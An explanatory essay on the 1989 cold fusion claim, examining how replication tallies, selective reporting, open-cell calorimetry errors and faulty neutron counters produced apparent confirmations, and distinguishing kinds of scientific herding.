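# Herd behaviour and the misreading of noise in scientific and media frenzies, with cold fusion as the main case

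## The 1989 cold fusion claim and the terms needed to judge it

On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced at a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, powers the sun, and physicists had spent decades trying to draw useful energy from it at temperatures of millions of degrees. In *Cold fusion makes a comeback*, Yeates quotes Pons as telling reporters that "we have established a sustained nuclear fusion reaction" by considerably simpler means. The claimed process soon became known as cold fusion, meaning the fusion of hydrogen nuclei at or near room temperature inside a metal.

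Scores of research groups tried to repeat the result that spring. Some reported heat or nuclear particles, most found nothing, and in November a government panel judged the evidence unconvincing. The episode is an unusually well documented example of a pattern that also occurs elsewhere in science and in the news. A startling claim spreads fast, many people test it or look for what it describes at once, and some report finding it even if the claim is false. People often put this down to herd behaviour, a loose term for several different things.

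The university had reasons to hurry. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on a similar idea, and according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024), the two groups had agreed to submit their papers on the same day. Pons and Fleischmann submitted theirs early, and administrators then called the press conference before publication to protect patent claims. Fleischmann and Pons's *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989) was a "preliminary note" that reached the journal on 13 March and came out on 10 April. For more than two weeks after the press conference, anyone trying to repeat the experiment had to work without the published paper.

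### The cell

The apparatus was a double-walled glass tube about the size of an iced-tea glass. It held heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron in its nucleus as well as the usual proton. A lithium salt helped the water carry current. A palladium rod, 10 centimetres long and 1 to 4 millimetres thick, stood in the middle as the cathode (negative electrode), and a platinum wire around it was the anode. The current splits the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbles off at the platinum, and deuterium, which collects on the palladium. Much of the deuterium soaks into the metal, until there is nearly one deuterium atom for every palladium atom.

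In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989), Pons told Congress that the deuterium inside the palladium differed from the deuterium outside by about 0.8 volts, and that getting the same effect by squeezing gas would take a billion billion billion atmospheres. He thought nuclei might fuse under such conditions. The government panel disagreed. Its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), put the equivalent pressure at about 15,000 atmospheres. The panel also pointed out that deuterium atoms in palladium sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart, over twice their distance in a molecule of ordinary deuterium gas, which does not measurably fuse.

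The main evidence was heat. Calorimetry, the measurement of heat produced or absorbed, worked here by comparing the temperature of the cell with that of a water bath around it, after calibration with a small heater of known power. Some of the electrical energy never shows up as heat, because it leaves with the escaping gas, so the experimenter subtracts it:

excess power = heat measured − current × (voltage − 1.53 volts)

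A cell that runs at 1 ampere and 4 volts draws 4 watts. About 1.5 watts of that leave as gas, and some 2.5 watts should appear as heat. Excess heat is any heat beyond what the electrical input and known chemistry account for. Fleischmann and Pons reported excesses of 5 to 111 per cent of the input, and in the best cases more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours. The press heard larger numbers, such as four times the input. Fleischmann told the House committee that the highest multiples on the slides were projections to a more efficient cell, which he and Pons had not built. The Energy Research Advisory Board noted that most of the excesses laboratories went on to claim were well below the 1.53-volt correction for the gas, so those claims depended heavily on that correction being right.

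Attempting the experiment took no special equipment. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two postdoctoral chemists, Reginald Penner and Michael Sailor, read about the announcement in the next morning's newspaper and had a cell running that day. They found palladium wire in the building and, after hesitating for ten minutes, spent $60 on 100 grams of heavy water, according to *Quest for Fusion* (1989) in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science. On the same Friday, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory met the physicist Edward Teller to plan their own attempt. Doing the experiment well was harder. Time described researchers working from "murky faxes" and television pictures, and the Caltech group needed about a week to learn what was dissolved in the water.

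### What fusion has to leave behind

Two deuterium nuclei are known to fuse in three ways:

- into helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV);
- into tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV;
- into helium-4 and a gamma ray, releasing 23.85 MeV.

The neutron and tritium reactions happen about equally often. The helium-4 reaction is some ten million times rarer.

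We can use these figures to calculate how many particles should accompany a given amount of fusion heat. The two common reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt (one joule a second) of fusion heat takes roughly 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Half of them make a neutron and half make a tritium atom, so a watt should come with a little under a trillion of each every second. Charles Barnes, a Caltech physicist, remembered being disappointed when the first cell gave no neutrons and then relieved, since nobody had taken proper precautions, and a flux of that size would have set off the laboratory's radiation alarms at once.

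Fleischmann and Pons reported about 10,000 neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre of palladium. At 10 watts per cubic centimetre, there should have been about 10 trillion, a billion times more. Pons conceded the shortfall before Congress. He attributed most of the heat to some nuclear reaction that nobody had yet considered. By May even the figure of 10,000 was in doubt. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reported that the two chemists no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements.

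Even if every fusion took the tritium route, the fast tritium nuclei would strike deuterium in the metal and the water and, by the panel's estimate, still produce about 100 million neutrons a second per watt. If instead every fusion produced helium-4 and the metal somehow absorbed the energy that normally leaves as a gamma ray, this rare reaction would have to speed up more than ten trillion times relative to the other two. It would also leave helium behind, which the panel had not seen in any electrode. So a believer had to accept both that fusion was happening at a rate that theory ruled out and that it was happening without its usual products. This is a strong argument against calling the heat fusion, but it does not by itself show that anyone measured the heat wrongly.

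### Jones's neutrons

People often treat Jones's claim as part of the Utah one, though the two had little in common beyond heavy water and electrodes. Jones, Palmer and colleagues (1989), in *Observation of Cold Nuclear Fusion in Condensed Matter*, used small jars, mostly with titanium in place of palladium, and a detector that could estimate a neutron's energy. They reported a bump in the counts at about 2.5 MeV, the energy expected of fusion neutrons, and none with ordinary water. Jones did not try to measure heat, because an average rate of 0.06 neutrons a second meant there would be too little heat to measure. Jones told Congress that such yields amounted to between a billionth and a trillionth of a watt, and compared the gap between them and useful power to the gap between a dollar bill and the national debt.

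The signal was also faint at the detector, which caught about one neutron in a hundred. The average rate therefore works out at roughly two extra counts an hour, on top of a background of about four. Jones and colleagues put the peak at over five standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which would normally rule chance out. The Energy Research Advisory Board thought this somewhat overstated, because the group had singled out one peak, at one energy, in one of a number of experiments, and because the background of cosmic-ray neutrons can vary by 20 per cent with the weather and the sun. Still, this was a different kind of claim, since if true it would have interested physicists but changed nothing about energy supply.

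### March to November 1989

Most of these dates come from the panel's report. The October workshop appears in Messinger, Metzler and Price's *Gatekeeping* (2026), a sympathetic history of cold fusion. Some of its authors work in the field.

- **23 March:** Pons and Fleischmann hold their press conference.
- **10 April:** Their paper appears.
- **11 April:** A group at Texas A&M University announces that it has confirmed the excess heat.
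- **24 April:** The US Secretary of Energy asks the Energy Research Advisory Board for an assessment.
- **26 April:** Pons, Fleischmann and Jones testify before the House committee.
- **27 April:** *Nature* publishes Jones's paper.
- **1 May:** At the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, Nathan Lewis of Caltech reports no excess heat.
- **9 May:** At the Electrochemical Society's meeting in Los Angeles, several groups report excess heat.
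- **23–25 May:** Both sides present results at a workshop in Santa Fe.
- **19 June:** The Texas A&M group that announced on 11 April retracts.
- **August:** The University of Utah sets up a cold fusion institute with $4.5 million.
- **Mid-October:** Sceptics and advocates meet again at a workshop in Washington.
- **8 November:** The Board approves its final report, which advises against any special funding but favours modest support for careful experiments.

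### Background, error and replication

A neutron detector registers counts even when the effect being sought is absent. These counts, called the *background*, come from sources such as cosmic rays and traces of uranium in the detector's own steel. At Caltech, the chemists would cheer when the total went from six to eight. Steve Kellogg, a physicist who knew the instrument, began betting them pennies on the next total. He always bet on the background level and, by his own account, always won. Random counts vary by about the square root of their average, so a detector that averages six will often read four or eight from background alone.

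A *false positive* is a report of an effect that is not there. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. A *false negative* is a failure to find an effect that is there. On their first day, Penner and Sailor guessed wrongly what Utah had added to the water and used perchloric acid instead of a lithium salt. If cold fusion had been real and had needed the lithium, their null result would have been a false negative. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. Messinger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts risk acquitting the guilty to avoid convicting the innocent. They argue that with cheap, clean energy at stake, scientists should have worried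 more about missing a real effect.

Chance errors tend to cancel out over many measurements. A *systematic error* pushes the result the same way each time, so repetition does not remove it and may make people more confident in the wrong result. For example, a thermometer in the warm part of a badly stirred cell will read too high every time.

*Replication* means repeating an experiment closely enough for the result to count for or against the original claim. The first Caltech cells hardly met that standard. In late April the group built a much closer copy, using newspaper photographs of Pons holding the cell and judging its size from his finger.

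The hardest of these problems to see from outside is *selective reporting*, when people publish or announce some results, usually positive ones, more readily than others. At Baltimore, Douglas Morrison, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, sorted the reports by country. As Kellogg remembered the talk, every report from the Soviet Union and China was positive. Kellogg inferred that other laboratories there must have tried and failed without anyone hearing about it. That is plausible, but it was a guess about results nobody had seen.

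### Three things people call herding

Penner and Sailor started their cell in response to the same news that Livermore was reacting to, not because Livermore was starting one. A rush of this kind does not require anyone to follow anyone else's judgement. Each person may be behaving sensibly, given a cheap experiment and an enormous possible prize. The result can still look like a stampede, and this rush had some of the effects of one. By the time Sailor reached a Long Beach dealer to collect what was supposedly the last palladium in southern California, the price had risen past the $100 he had brought.

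*Copying others' conclusions* is different because people adopt somebody else's answer after setting aside their own evidence or without gathering any. They can copy belief or disbelief. Gordon Miskelly, who ran Caltech's heat measurements, did the opposite. Whenever he heard a rumour that someone had found excess heat, he went back to the laboratory, at midnight if necessary, and recalibrated the cells. The Baltimore audience is harder to classify. Kellogg recalled that about half of it left after Lewis's talk, before the remaining speakers. That looks a little like copying, but those who left had just heard a detailed account of the evidence.

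Laboratories can also agree because they share the same mistake. The Energy Research Advisory Board found that most claims of neutrons from electrochemical cells were withdrawn or scaled back after the experimenters discovered problems with their counters, particularly with one common type. Some counters responded to humidity and others to vibration. Ten groups that each set such a counter beside a warm, wet cell could all report neutrons without communicating. Keeping laboratories apart until they had finished would stop them copying one another, but somebody would have to use a different type of instrument to detect a fault their counters shared.

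## How many laboratories confirmed cold fusion, and how many did not

Nobody kept a register of the laboratories that tried to repeat the Utah experiment. A chemist could run a cell for a fortnight, find nothing and go back to other work without telling anyone. Three counts survive, all by people who collected reports as they came in. The government panel found 16 groups with excess heat and 26 without. Douglas Morrison of CERN found 33 positive papers and 63 negative ones. Fritz Will, director of Utah's National Cold Fusion Institute, listed 92 groups with positive evidence and no negative groups.

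Neither Morrison nor Will was neutral. Morrison was a critic who had lectured on mistaken results in science for 13 years, and he presented cold fusion as another of them in *Douglas R.O. Morrison's Cold Fusion News* (1989), a newsletter he e-mailed to fellow physicists. Will's institute depended on there being something to study, but Morrison (1992) reported in *Douglas R.O. Morrison's Cold Fusion Updates* that Will had joined scientists at General Electric in finding major errors in Pons and Fleischmann's analysis.

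### The panel's tables

The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel listed five groups that had reported excess heat in published papers or finished manuscripts, and 13 that had reported none. Two of the five were at Texas A&M, and the others were at Utah, Stanford and Minnesota. The 13 included groups at MIT, Caltech, Bell Labs and two Canadian laboratories. The panel listed another 11 groups with excess heat and 13 without it from internal reports and private communications. It left the measurements out of this second list because it could seldom examine how the groups had made them, and many of the groups called their own results preliminary.

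Counting groups is crude because it ignores how many cells each group ran and what it looked for. One of the Texas A&M groups saw heat in 3 of 10 cells, and the Minnesota group in 2 of 3, and each counts as one positive. A group in Idaho ran more than 20 cells without seeing any heat, and counts as one negative. Argonne National Laboratory also counts as one negative, though its *Summary of Cold Nuclear Fusion Experiments at ANL* (1989) describes searches for neutrons, protons, tritium, gamma rays and light as well as heat, none of which supported the claims.

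The panel also found that groups reporting heat sometimes gave complete cells or materials to other laboratories, which in most cases could not confirm the effect. When the panel visited several of the laboratories, it saw no cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

Some organisations said to have confirmed cold fusion had not done so. In the summer of 1989, a University of Utah report to a state advisory council named several "silent" organisations that had confirmed the effect without publishing, including General Electric, with 15 per cent excess heat. Morrison followed this up in *Cold Fusion Heats Up! New Institutes Founded*, citing a radio interview with Hugo Rossi, who ran the cold fusion institute before Will. Rossi had explained that General Electric's scientists took three Utah cells home to measure for themselves. He said that they had doubts about the calibration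 and that, on a conservative view, the 15 per cent would disappear. By then the council, which Morrison says had heard only positive results, had voted unanimously to accept the Utah work as confirmed.

The scientific meetings would not have given a much better idea of the balance of results. According to Morrison's *Review of Cold Fusion* (1990), the organisers of the Santa Fe workshop had more negative results than positive ones to choose from. They scheduled equal numbers of each in order to be fair, so people who watched by satellite saw what looked like an even split.

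### Morrison's count and the unpublished experiments

Morrison's own tally covered papers published up to June 1990, mostly from a bibliography that Dieter Britz of Aarhus had compiled. Of 97 experimental papers, 33 were positive, 63 were negative and one was undecided. The share of positive results was smaller for heat (6 positive, 21 negative) than for neutrons (27 positive, 47 negative). Most theoretical papers were positive, with 53 positive, 24 negative and 14 undecided. Morrison thought this was because most of the positive theorists had assumed the effect was real and worked out what would follow.

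He guessed from contacts in many countries that about 80 per cent of experiments were never published, and that most of those were negative. If the 97 published papers are a fifth of the total, there were about 485 experiments, of which 388 went unpublished. If all 388 were negative, the 33 positive papers make up about 7 per cent of all experiments, compared with 34 per cent of the published ones.

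But Morrison said only that most of the unpublished experiments were negative. If one in five was positive, that adds 78 positives and raises the share of positives to 23 per cent. The panel's tables also fit his argument poorly. In papers, 5 of 18 groups had seen heat (28 per cent), compared with 11 of 24 in private reports (46 per cent). If negative results go unpublished, the private reports should have been more negative than the papers.

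This does not refute Morrison, because people who wrote to a government panel are a poor sample of people who ran a cell. A group that had seen one strange burst of heat had a reason to write, and the panel's second list accepted bursts in some cells as positive results. A group that gave up after two weeks had less to report. Failures were probably less likely than successes to leave any record. But the 80 per cent figure is one well-connected critic's impression, and the 7 per cent figure depends on it entirely.

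### Will's list

*Groups Reporting Cold Fusion Evidence* (Will, 1990), a list dated 12 September 1990, includes any group that had reported at least one of heat, tritium, neutrons, gamma rays or helium. The sources range from journal papers to newspaper articles and personal communications, and only 21 entries cite a paper in a refereed journal. Seven have a question mark against the result. Eleven come from a single institution, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Bombay, and three come from Will's own institute and the University of Utah.

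A group could be on the list without usually getting positive results. Kevin Wolf of Texas A&M is rightly listed, because Wolf (1990) reported tritium in nine cells and some neutrons, but the same paper describes most of the neutron searches, over 25 cells, as negative. Francesco Scaramuzzi's group at Frascati, in Italy, is listed for reporting neutrons from titanium and deuterium gas. Ten months before the date on the list, the Energy Research Advisory Board had reported word from Frascati that nobody had been able to confirm those neutrons.

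Groups also moved between the negative and positive counts. The panel listed the Naval Weapons Center in California among its 13 published negatives in November 1989, but by the following September Will counted it as a positive.

Will recorded no failures, so his list can't be used to calculate a success rate, but it can be used to check the assumption that every unpublished experiment was negative. About 70 of his groups had positive evidence that had not appeared in a refereed journal. If we treat each as one experiment and add them to Morrison's 33 papers, the positive share of 485 rises from 7 to about 21 per cent. This estimate is rough, because groups are not experiments and the 485 is a guess, but it suggests that 7 per cent is too low. The two men's figures also need not conflict, since 92 groups could have honestly reported positive results while several times as many attempts failed.

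### The split between regions

When Morrison sorted the reports for his Baltimore talk, a laboratory's result seemed to depend on its location. He put northern Europe, the major US laboratories and some other parts of North America in one zone and the rest of the world in another.

| Reports received | Zone A: northern Europe, major US laboratories, parts of North America | Zone B: everywhere else |
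|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 May 1989 | 1 positive, 18 negative | 25 positive, 2 negative |
| 3 to 24 May 1989 | 2 positive, 16 negative | 6 positive, 11 negative |

(In a newsletter that autumn, Morrison printed the second pair of figures for zone A the wrong way round. He described the zone in the same passage as still overwhelmingly negative, so this must be a slip.)

Chance is not a serious explanation for the first row. There were 46 early reports, 26 positive and 20 negative. If they were shuffled and dealt into piles of 19 and 27, the probability that the pile of 19 would get no more than one positive is about one in 800 million. This figure overstates the case, because Morrison drew the boundary after seeing the results, and because results from laboratories that copy one another's equipment are not independent. He also described the boundary differently at different times. In the newsletter,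 zone A included the parts of North America where the New York Times was the main serious newspaper. In a May 1989 press release, reprinted in New Energy Times' *The DROM "Cold Fusion" Archive*, he contrasted western Europe with eastern Europe, Italy, Asia and most of South America. Still, if he had a thousand boundaries to choose from, the probability would rise only to about one in 800,000.

In the second row, 8 of the 35 new reports were positive. If those 8 were distributed at random among the reports, zone A would have two or fewer of them about one time in ten. So within three weeks, most of the regional difference had gone. Nearly all of the change was in zone B, where the positive share fell from 93 to 35 per cent. A drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 11,000 times.

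Morrison attributed the split to local expectation, suggesting at the end of his review that "a desire to achieve the result expected in one's local community" affects some scientists for a time. He cites a newspaper poll in which 61 per cent of people in Utah said they believed in cold fusion and 15 per cent said they did not. But laboratories within the same institution also disagreed, more than we would expect if local mood decided the results. At the University of Florida, two retired professors on the lower floor of the nuclear science building announced that their one cell had produced tritium. A team of nine upstairs, which had been running cells for much longer, found none, and pointed out that their neighbours' heavy water was badly contaminated with tritium to begin with. Texas A&M and Oak Ridge each had groups on both sides of the panel's tables.

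In May 1989, Morrison had put it slightly differently, writing that results varied with the information available in each region. By the middle of April, physicists on his e-mail list knew about failed attempts and the missing neutrons, while most other people had only the newspapers. Such information could improve an experiment as well as change what people expected from it. Someone who hears that a counter responds to damp air may become more sceptical, but may also dry out the counter.

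Equipment could also explain some of the pattern. Morrison put the major US laboratories in zone A by definition, so part of the difference between his zones must come from how well equipped the laboratories were. Shared methods would also make results cluster. In Italy, several groups used Scaramuzzi's method, which relied on titanium and changing temperatures. One group in Genoa first confirmed his neutron results, then traced its own signals to causes such as ultrasound and humidity. When the Italian groups met at Varenna in September, they reported that they could not repeat their early successes.

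Morrison's count also depended on which reports reached him in Geneva through the press, private contacts and e-mail. He could easily hear about a failed experiment at Yale, but a failure in Beijing was unlikely to make the news. He thought any bias in his collection was small, though he had no way to measure it. Biased collection would also help explain what happened in May. A burst of counts can give a laboratory a positive result in an afternoon, while a convincing negative takes weeks of running and checking. Zone B's early reports could therefore have been mostly positive, with the negatives arriving later, even if no laboratory reversed its result.

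Unequal equipment and biased collection could together account for most of the split. Expectation may have added to it, but these figures are not enough to establish that. To find out, someone would have needed a list of every laboratory in both zones that had started an experiment, and the equipment each one used.

### Open, constant-temperature and closed cells

If excess heat were real, better instruments should have made it clearer. Morrison sorted the heat experiments into three types to see whether they had:

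- **Open cells**, the Utah type, let the gas escape. The experimenter has to assume that all of it does, and has to trust the calibration.
- **Constant-temperature cells** sit in surroundings that a heater keeps slightly above room temperature. If the cell gives off extra heat, the heater needs less power, and the experimenter measures the saving.
- **Closed cells** have a catalyst inside that turns the gas back into heavy water, so nobody has to correct for energy that leaves with it. The ones Morrison counted were also kept at constant temperature.

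In conversation with Morrison, Fleischmann agreed that a closed calorimeter made the best experiment.

All eight laboratories that reported excess heat had used open cells. Seven others also used open cells but found no excess heat, with upper limits of between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the input. Five laboratories with constant-temperature cells found none either, and neither did the two with closed cells, at Karlsruhe and the University of British Columbia. The British Columbia group compared palladium with platinum, which should not produce the effect, and found that the ratio of the power from the two was 1.000 ± 0.003.

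If the type of cell made no difference, the chance that all eight positive results among the 22 laboratories would come from the 15 with open cells is about 2 per cent. That is decent evidence that the type of cell mattered, but it depends on Morrison's decision to leave out Michael McKubre of SRI International in California, who had reported bursts of heat amounting to about 1 per cent of the energy put in. Morrison left him out because he could not tell whether McKubre's cell was closed. If we count it as a closed cell with a positive result, the 2 per cent becomes 7 per cent. The Energy Research Advisory Board was more cautious than Morrison, and wrote that "most" experimenters with properly closed cells had found no excess heat. Open cells made false positives easier to get, but nearly half of the laboratories that used them found no excess heat.

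Morrison found a similar pattern among the neutron claims. In ten reports of steady neutron production, two of them since withdrawn, the claimed output ranged from 0.04 to 40,000 neutrons a second. He knew the raw counts for six, and in every one the signal was three to five times the background. It would be odd for real sources of such different strengths all to produce counts just a few times each detector's background. More sensitive searches mostly found nothing. In the panel's table of neutron results, eight groups set upper limits on neutron production at half of Jones's highest rate or less, and one group besides Jones reported a positive figure.

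### Harwell

Morrison thought the biggest and most complete attempt to replicate cold fusion was at Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory where Fleischmann was a consultant. Fleischmann told David Williams, who led the work, about the experiment on 13 March 1989, ten days before it became public, and helped the team at the start. It would therefore be hard to argue that Harwell had misunderstood the procedure. Morrison put the cost at half a million dollars, with another $6 million of equipment in use.

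According to the panel's table, Williams's team ran 11 heavy-water cells for up to 33 days and compared them with 14 control cells that had ordinary water, or platinum in place of palladium. The team used palladium rods, beads and ribbons from several sources, and currents covering most of the range Fleischmann and Pons had used. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays. Harwell announced the result in June and ended the programme. Michael Spicer, answering a question in the UK Parliament for the Department of Energy, said this was because it had "shown no evidence of fusion reactions".

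How much Harwell's 11 failures should count depends on how often a cell is supposed to work. The Texas A&M group with 3 successes in 10 implied a rate of about 30 per cent. If that was right, and Harwell's cells were as good, the chance of 11 failures in a row was about 2 per cent. If only one cell in ten works, the chance was 31 per cent, and Harwell could simply have been unlucky. One Los Alamos researcher had reported an even lower rate, with extra tritium in 2 cells out of 70. The panel admitted that believers can discount any good experiment that fails by saying that the cell did not work for some unknown reason. Harwell's results counted heavily against the claim Pons and Fleischmann had made in March, that the effect was strong and easy to produce, but much less against a claim that the effect came and went unpredictably.

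### The joint experiment at Yale

Jones's claim to have detected neutrons got a more direct test, because he agreed to take part. Moshe Gai, a physicist at Yale, had been looking for neutrons with colleagues from Brookhaven National Laboratory. In *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989), Gai, Rugari, France and colleagues put the number of neutrons at least 50 times below what Jones had reported. At the Santa Fe workshop in May, Gai challenged Jones from the floor to bring a working cell to Yale, and Jones accepted.

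By this time Jones was involved in a second claim. With Howard Menlove's group at Los Alamos, he had put titanium chips and high-pressure deuterium gas into steel cylinders, cooled them in liquid nitrogen and let them warm up. About 30 per cent of the samples gave off sudden bursts of up to 100 neutrons. The Yale experiment, reported in *Upper Limits on Neutron Bursts Emitted from Ti in Pressurized D2 Gas* (Rugari, France and colleagues, 1989), tested for these bursts using cylinders of essentially the same design, many of them filled with chips from Jones's own university. Twelve detectors surrounded the cylinders. Counters above them registered cosmic rays, so that the team could discard any neutrons that arrived at the same time as one, and about 20 tons of concrete blocks helped keep out stray neutrons.

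Over ten days in August, they counted for 103 hours with the cylinders in place and for 28 hours without them to measure the background. They saw nothing like a burst of 100 neutrons. The largest events set off five or six detectors at once. Two of these occurred with the cylinders and two without, although the background runs were much shorter. All four coincided with cosmic rays. The team concluded that any burst from the cylinders must have involved fewer than 27 neutrons.

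Jones was a co-author, which makes this a better test than another failure by a sceptic. But the Yale system could only recognise a burst that ended within 20 millionths of a second, whereas the Los Alamos detector had collected its bursts over 128 millionths. The difference may not matter much, since the Los Alamos detector slowed neutrons down before counting them, which would smear out even a very short burst. The interim report also covered only bursts, not the steady trickle of neutrons that Jones had first reported in *Nature*.

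Jones kept looking for neutrons, and two years later Jones (1991) reported that his group had repeated the electrolysis experiments with more sensitive detectors and had seen neutrons at up to 28 times the background. He and Menlove then took their experiments to Kamiokande, a giant detector in Japan. Morrison reported in April 1992 that, after many months of trying, they had failed to reproduce their early results. Jones's own laboratory also got a null result with palladium and heavy water cells, the kind Pons and Fleischmann had used, as Jones, Jones and colleagues reported in *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells*.

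## How laboratories mistook errors for fusion and explained away failures

In Morrison's count, all eight laboratories that reported excess heat had used open cells, which let the gas escape. Members of the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel visited several of the American groups that reported heat and checked their methods for possible errors. They found faults in every positive report they could examine in detail, though no single study had all of them.

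### Gas that never left the cell

An experimenter with an open cell adds 1.527 volts × current to the measured heat, to allow for the energy that leaves with the gas, and then subtracts the electrical input. This correction is right only if all the gas escapes. If some of the gas turns back into heavy water inside the cell (recombination), it releases its energy as heat. The measured heat already includes that energy, so the experimenter who adds the full correction counts it twice.

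Suppose a cell runs at 4 volts and 0.5 amperes, and so draws 2 watts. If all the gas escapes, it carries away 0.76 watts, and the cell gives off the other 1.24 watts as heat. The heat plus the correction for escaped gas equals the input, so there is no excess. But suppose 20 per cent of the gas recombines in the cell and nobody notices. This releases 0.15 watts, which raises the measured heat to 1.39 watts. The calculation still adds the full 0.76 watts for escaped gas, so it gives an excess of 0.15 watts, or 8 per cent of the input. Some groups divided by the input minus the gas correction, which would turn the same error into 12 per cent.

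Recombination can't create a false excess larger than the correction (0.76 watts here), because the correction already covers all the gas the cell makes. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989) checked Fleischmann and Pons's own figures against this limit in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, a report on MIT's attempt at the experiment. The excess was below the limit in seven of nine cases. Fleischmann and Pons had scaled up one of the other two results from a much shorter rod, and the other was close enough to the limit for ordinary errors to cover the difference. This undermines Fleischmann and Pons's argument that the heat was too great to have a chemical cause, but it doesn't show that recombination was the cause, since an excess near the limit would need nearly all of the gas to recombine.

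Defenders of the excess heat could reply that recombination is easy to check. The cell in the example should give off about 340 millilitres of gas an hour, so if a fifth of it recombined, nearly 70 millilitres would be missing. The Energy Research Advisory Board acknowledged that many groups had measured their gas for this reason. Recombination is a poor explanation for the results of any group that measured carefully and found almost no gas missing. But other groups had not measured their gas, or had not measured it precisely enough to rule out an effect the size of their excess heat. A surprising number had also left bare platinum or palladium, both good catalysts for recombination, above the liquid.

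### Calibration, stirring and stray voltages

To calculate heat from temperature, most groups switched on a small heater inside the running cell and worked out how many watts it took to raise the temperature by one degree. They then multiplied this figure by the whole temperature difference between the cell and the water bath. But each extra degree increases the cell's heat loss by more than the one before, so the last degree takes more power than the average one.

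For example, a cell that is 20 degrees warmer than the bath might give off 1.24 watts. That is an average of 0.062 watts per degree, but warming the cell by one more degree might take 0.064 watts. An experimenter who multiplies 0.064 by 20 gets 1.28 watts, which is 0.04 watts too many. The panel never saw a laboratory calibrate in enough detail to avoid this problem. It thought that a calibration error of a few per cent would invalidate nearly all the reports of excess heat. That seems too strong, because several of the claims in its own table were of 20 or 30 per cent.

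Poor mixing causes a different error, since the thermometer may sit in a warm spot. Physics Today reported that, at the Baltimore meeting, Nathan Lewis named unstirred cells and badly placed thermometers as sources of false heat readings, and that Walter Meyerhof of Stanford reached the same conclusion from a mathematical model. The MIT team relied on gas bubbles to stir its cells, but errors began to appear in the heat balance when the current fell below about 18 milliamperes per square centimetre of palladium. Fleischmann and Pons's lowest setting was 8, although their cells may have mixed better than MIT's at that current.

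The thermometers were another weak point. In several laboratories, the claimed excess was about half a degree. The usual electrical thermometer, a thermocouple, produces only about 20 millionths of a volt for a half-degree difference, and it sat in a liquid with a current running through it. If a few millionths of a volt leaked into the reading, the cell would seem warmer than it was.

The proponents had a good answer to lists of possible errors like this one. Groups at Texas A&M and Stanford saw heat with heavy water and none with ordinary water, and a faulty method should give false heat with both. The panel replied that the lithium salt conducts only about half as well in heavy water, so the electric field is usually stronger there and more voltage could leak into the thermometer. Groups that reported heat had also run far fewer control cells than test cells. If a fault gives false heat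 in three cells out of ten, a single control cell has a 70 per cent chance of showing none.

Corrections can also hide a real effect. MIT's heater readings drifted over 100 hours as the liquid level fell, and the team subtracted a straight line fitted to the drift. Topping up the cell brought the reading most of the way back, so the falling level probably caused the drift. But subtracting the line would also remove any real excess heat that grew slowly and steadily.

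The panel showed that these errors could happen, but it rarely traced a particular laboratory's heat to one of them. At Oak Ridge, one cell seemed to be out of balance by about 10 per cent for several hundred hours. The imbalance disappeared when the team ran the experiment at 5°C instead of 13°C, and the team did not understand why. The panel also could not explain a few reports of very large bursts of heat, in which cells warmed by tens of degrees or even boiled, because it thought calibration errors could not be that big. But it had heard of these bursts only from talks, the press and private messages, and one laboratory that had reported them saw no more after it switched to closed cells and better instruments.

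### Counters that responded to the wrong thing

On the first day at Caltech, a student held a Geiger counter over a cell and heard bursts of radiation. According to Engineering & Science, he noticed that the signal rose whenever Reginald Penner stepped forward and fell when he stepped back. The counter was picking up the radium paint on Penner's watch, a mistake that was easy to catch because Penner was moving around.

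The Georgia Tech team's error was harder to catch because its neutron detector responded to temperature. A running cell is warmer than an idle one, so the obvious check, switching the cell off, could make the false neutron counts disappear and seem to confirm that they were real. The team deserves credit for finding the fault.

At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, researchers set up three neutron detectors underground, where the background was about a thousand times lower. Individual detectors occasionally gave steady signals and sudden bursts much like those other laboratories had attributed to cold fusion. If neutrons had been coming from the cell, all three detectors should have registered them together, but they never did. Similar faults may or may not have caused the bursts reported at Frascati and Los Alamos, but a laboratory with only one detector would have had trouble telling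 such faults from real neutrons.

This kind of fault would also explain why the neutron signals Morrison compared were all three to five times the background, although the claimed outputs differed by a factor of a million. The number of counts a cell adds is its output multiplied by the fraction of neutrons the detector catches. If the cells had produced these signals, the laboratories with the strongest cells must also have had the least sensitive detectors, almost in proportion.

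Laboratories with worse detectors tended to report larger signals, which is partly to be expected because nobody announces a signal far below the background. But a laboratory with a good detector could also have seen a huge signal. Caltech's detector was about 100,000 times as sensitive to neutrons as Utah's. Even MIT's first, fairly crude counter should have reached about 100 times its background if MIT's cells had matched Utah's, but it stayed at 0.7 counts a minute whether the cells were on or off.

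Suppose the extra counts came from damp, heat or electrical noise in the counters. People would overlook a few false counts and look for a fault if there were very many, so reported counts would tend to be a few times the background. Someone with a poor detector would then calculate a large output from these counts, while someone with a good detector would calculate a small one. The six reports for which Morrison had raw counts fit this pattern.

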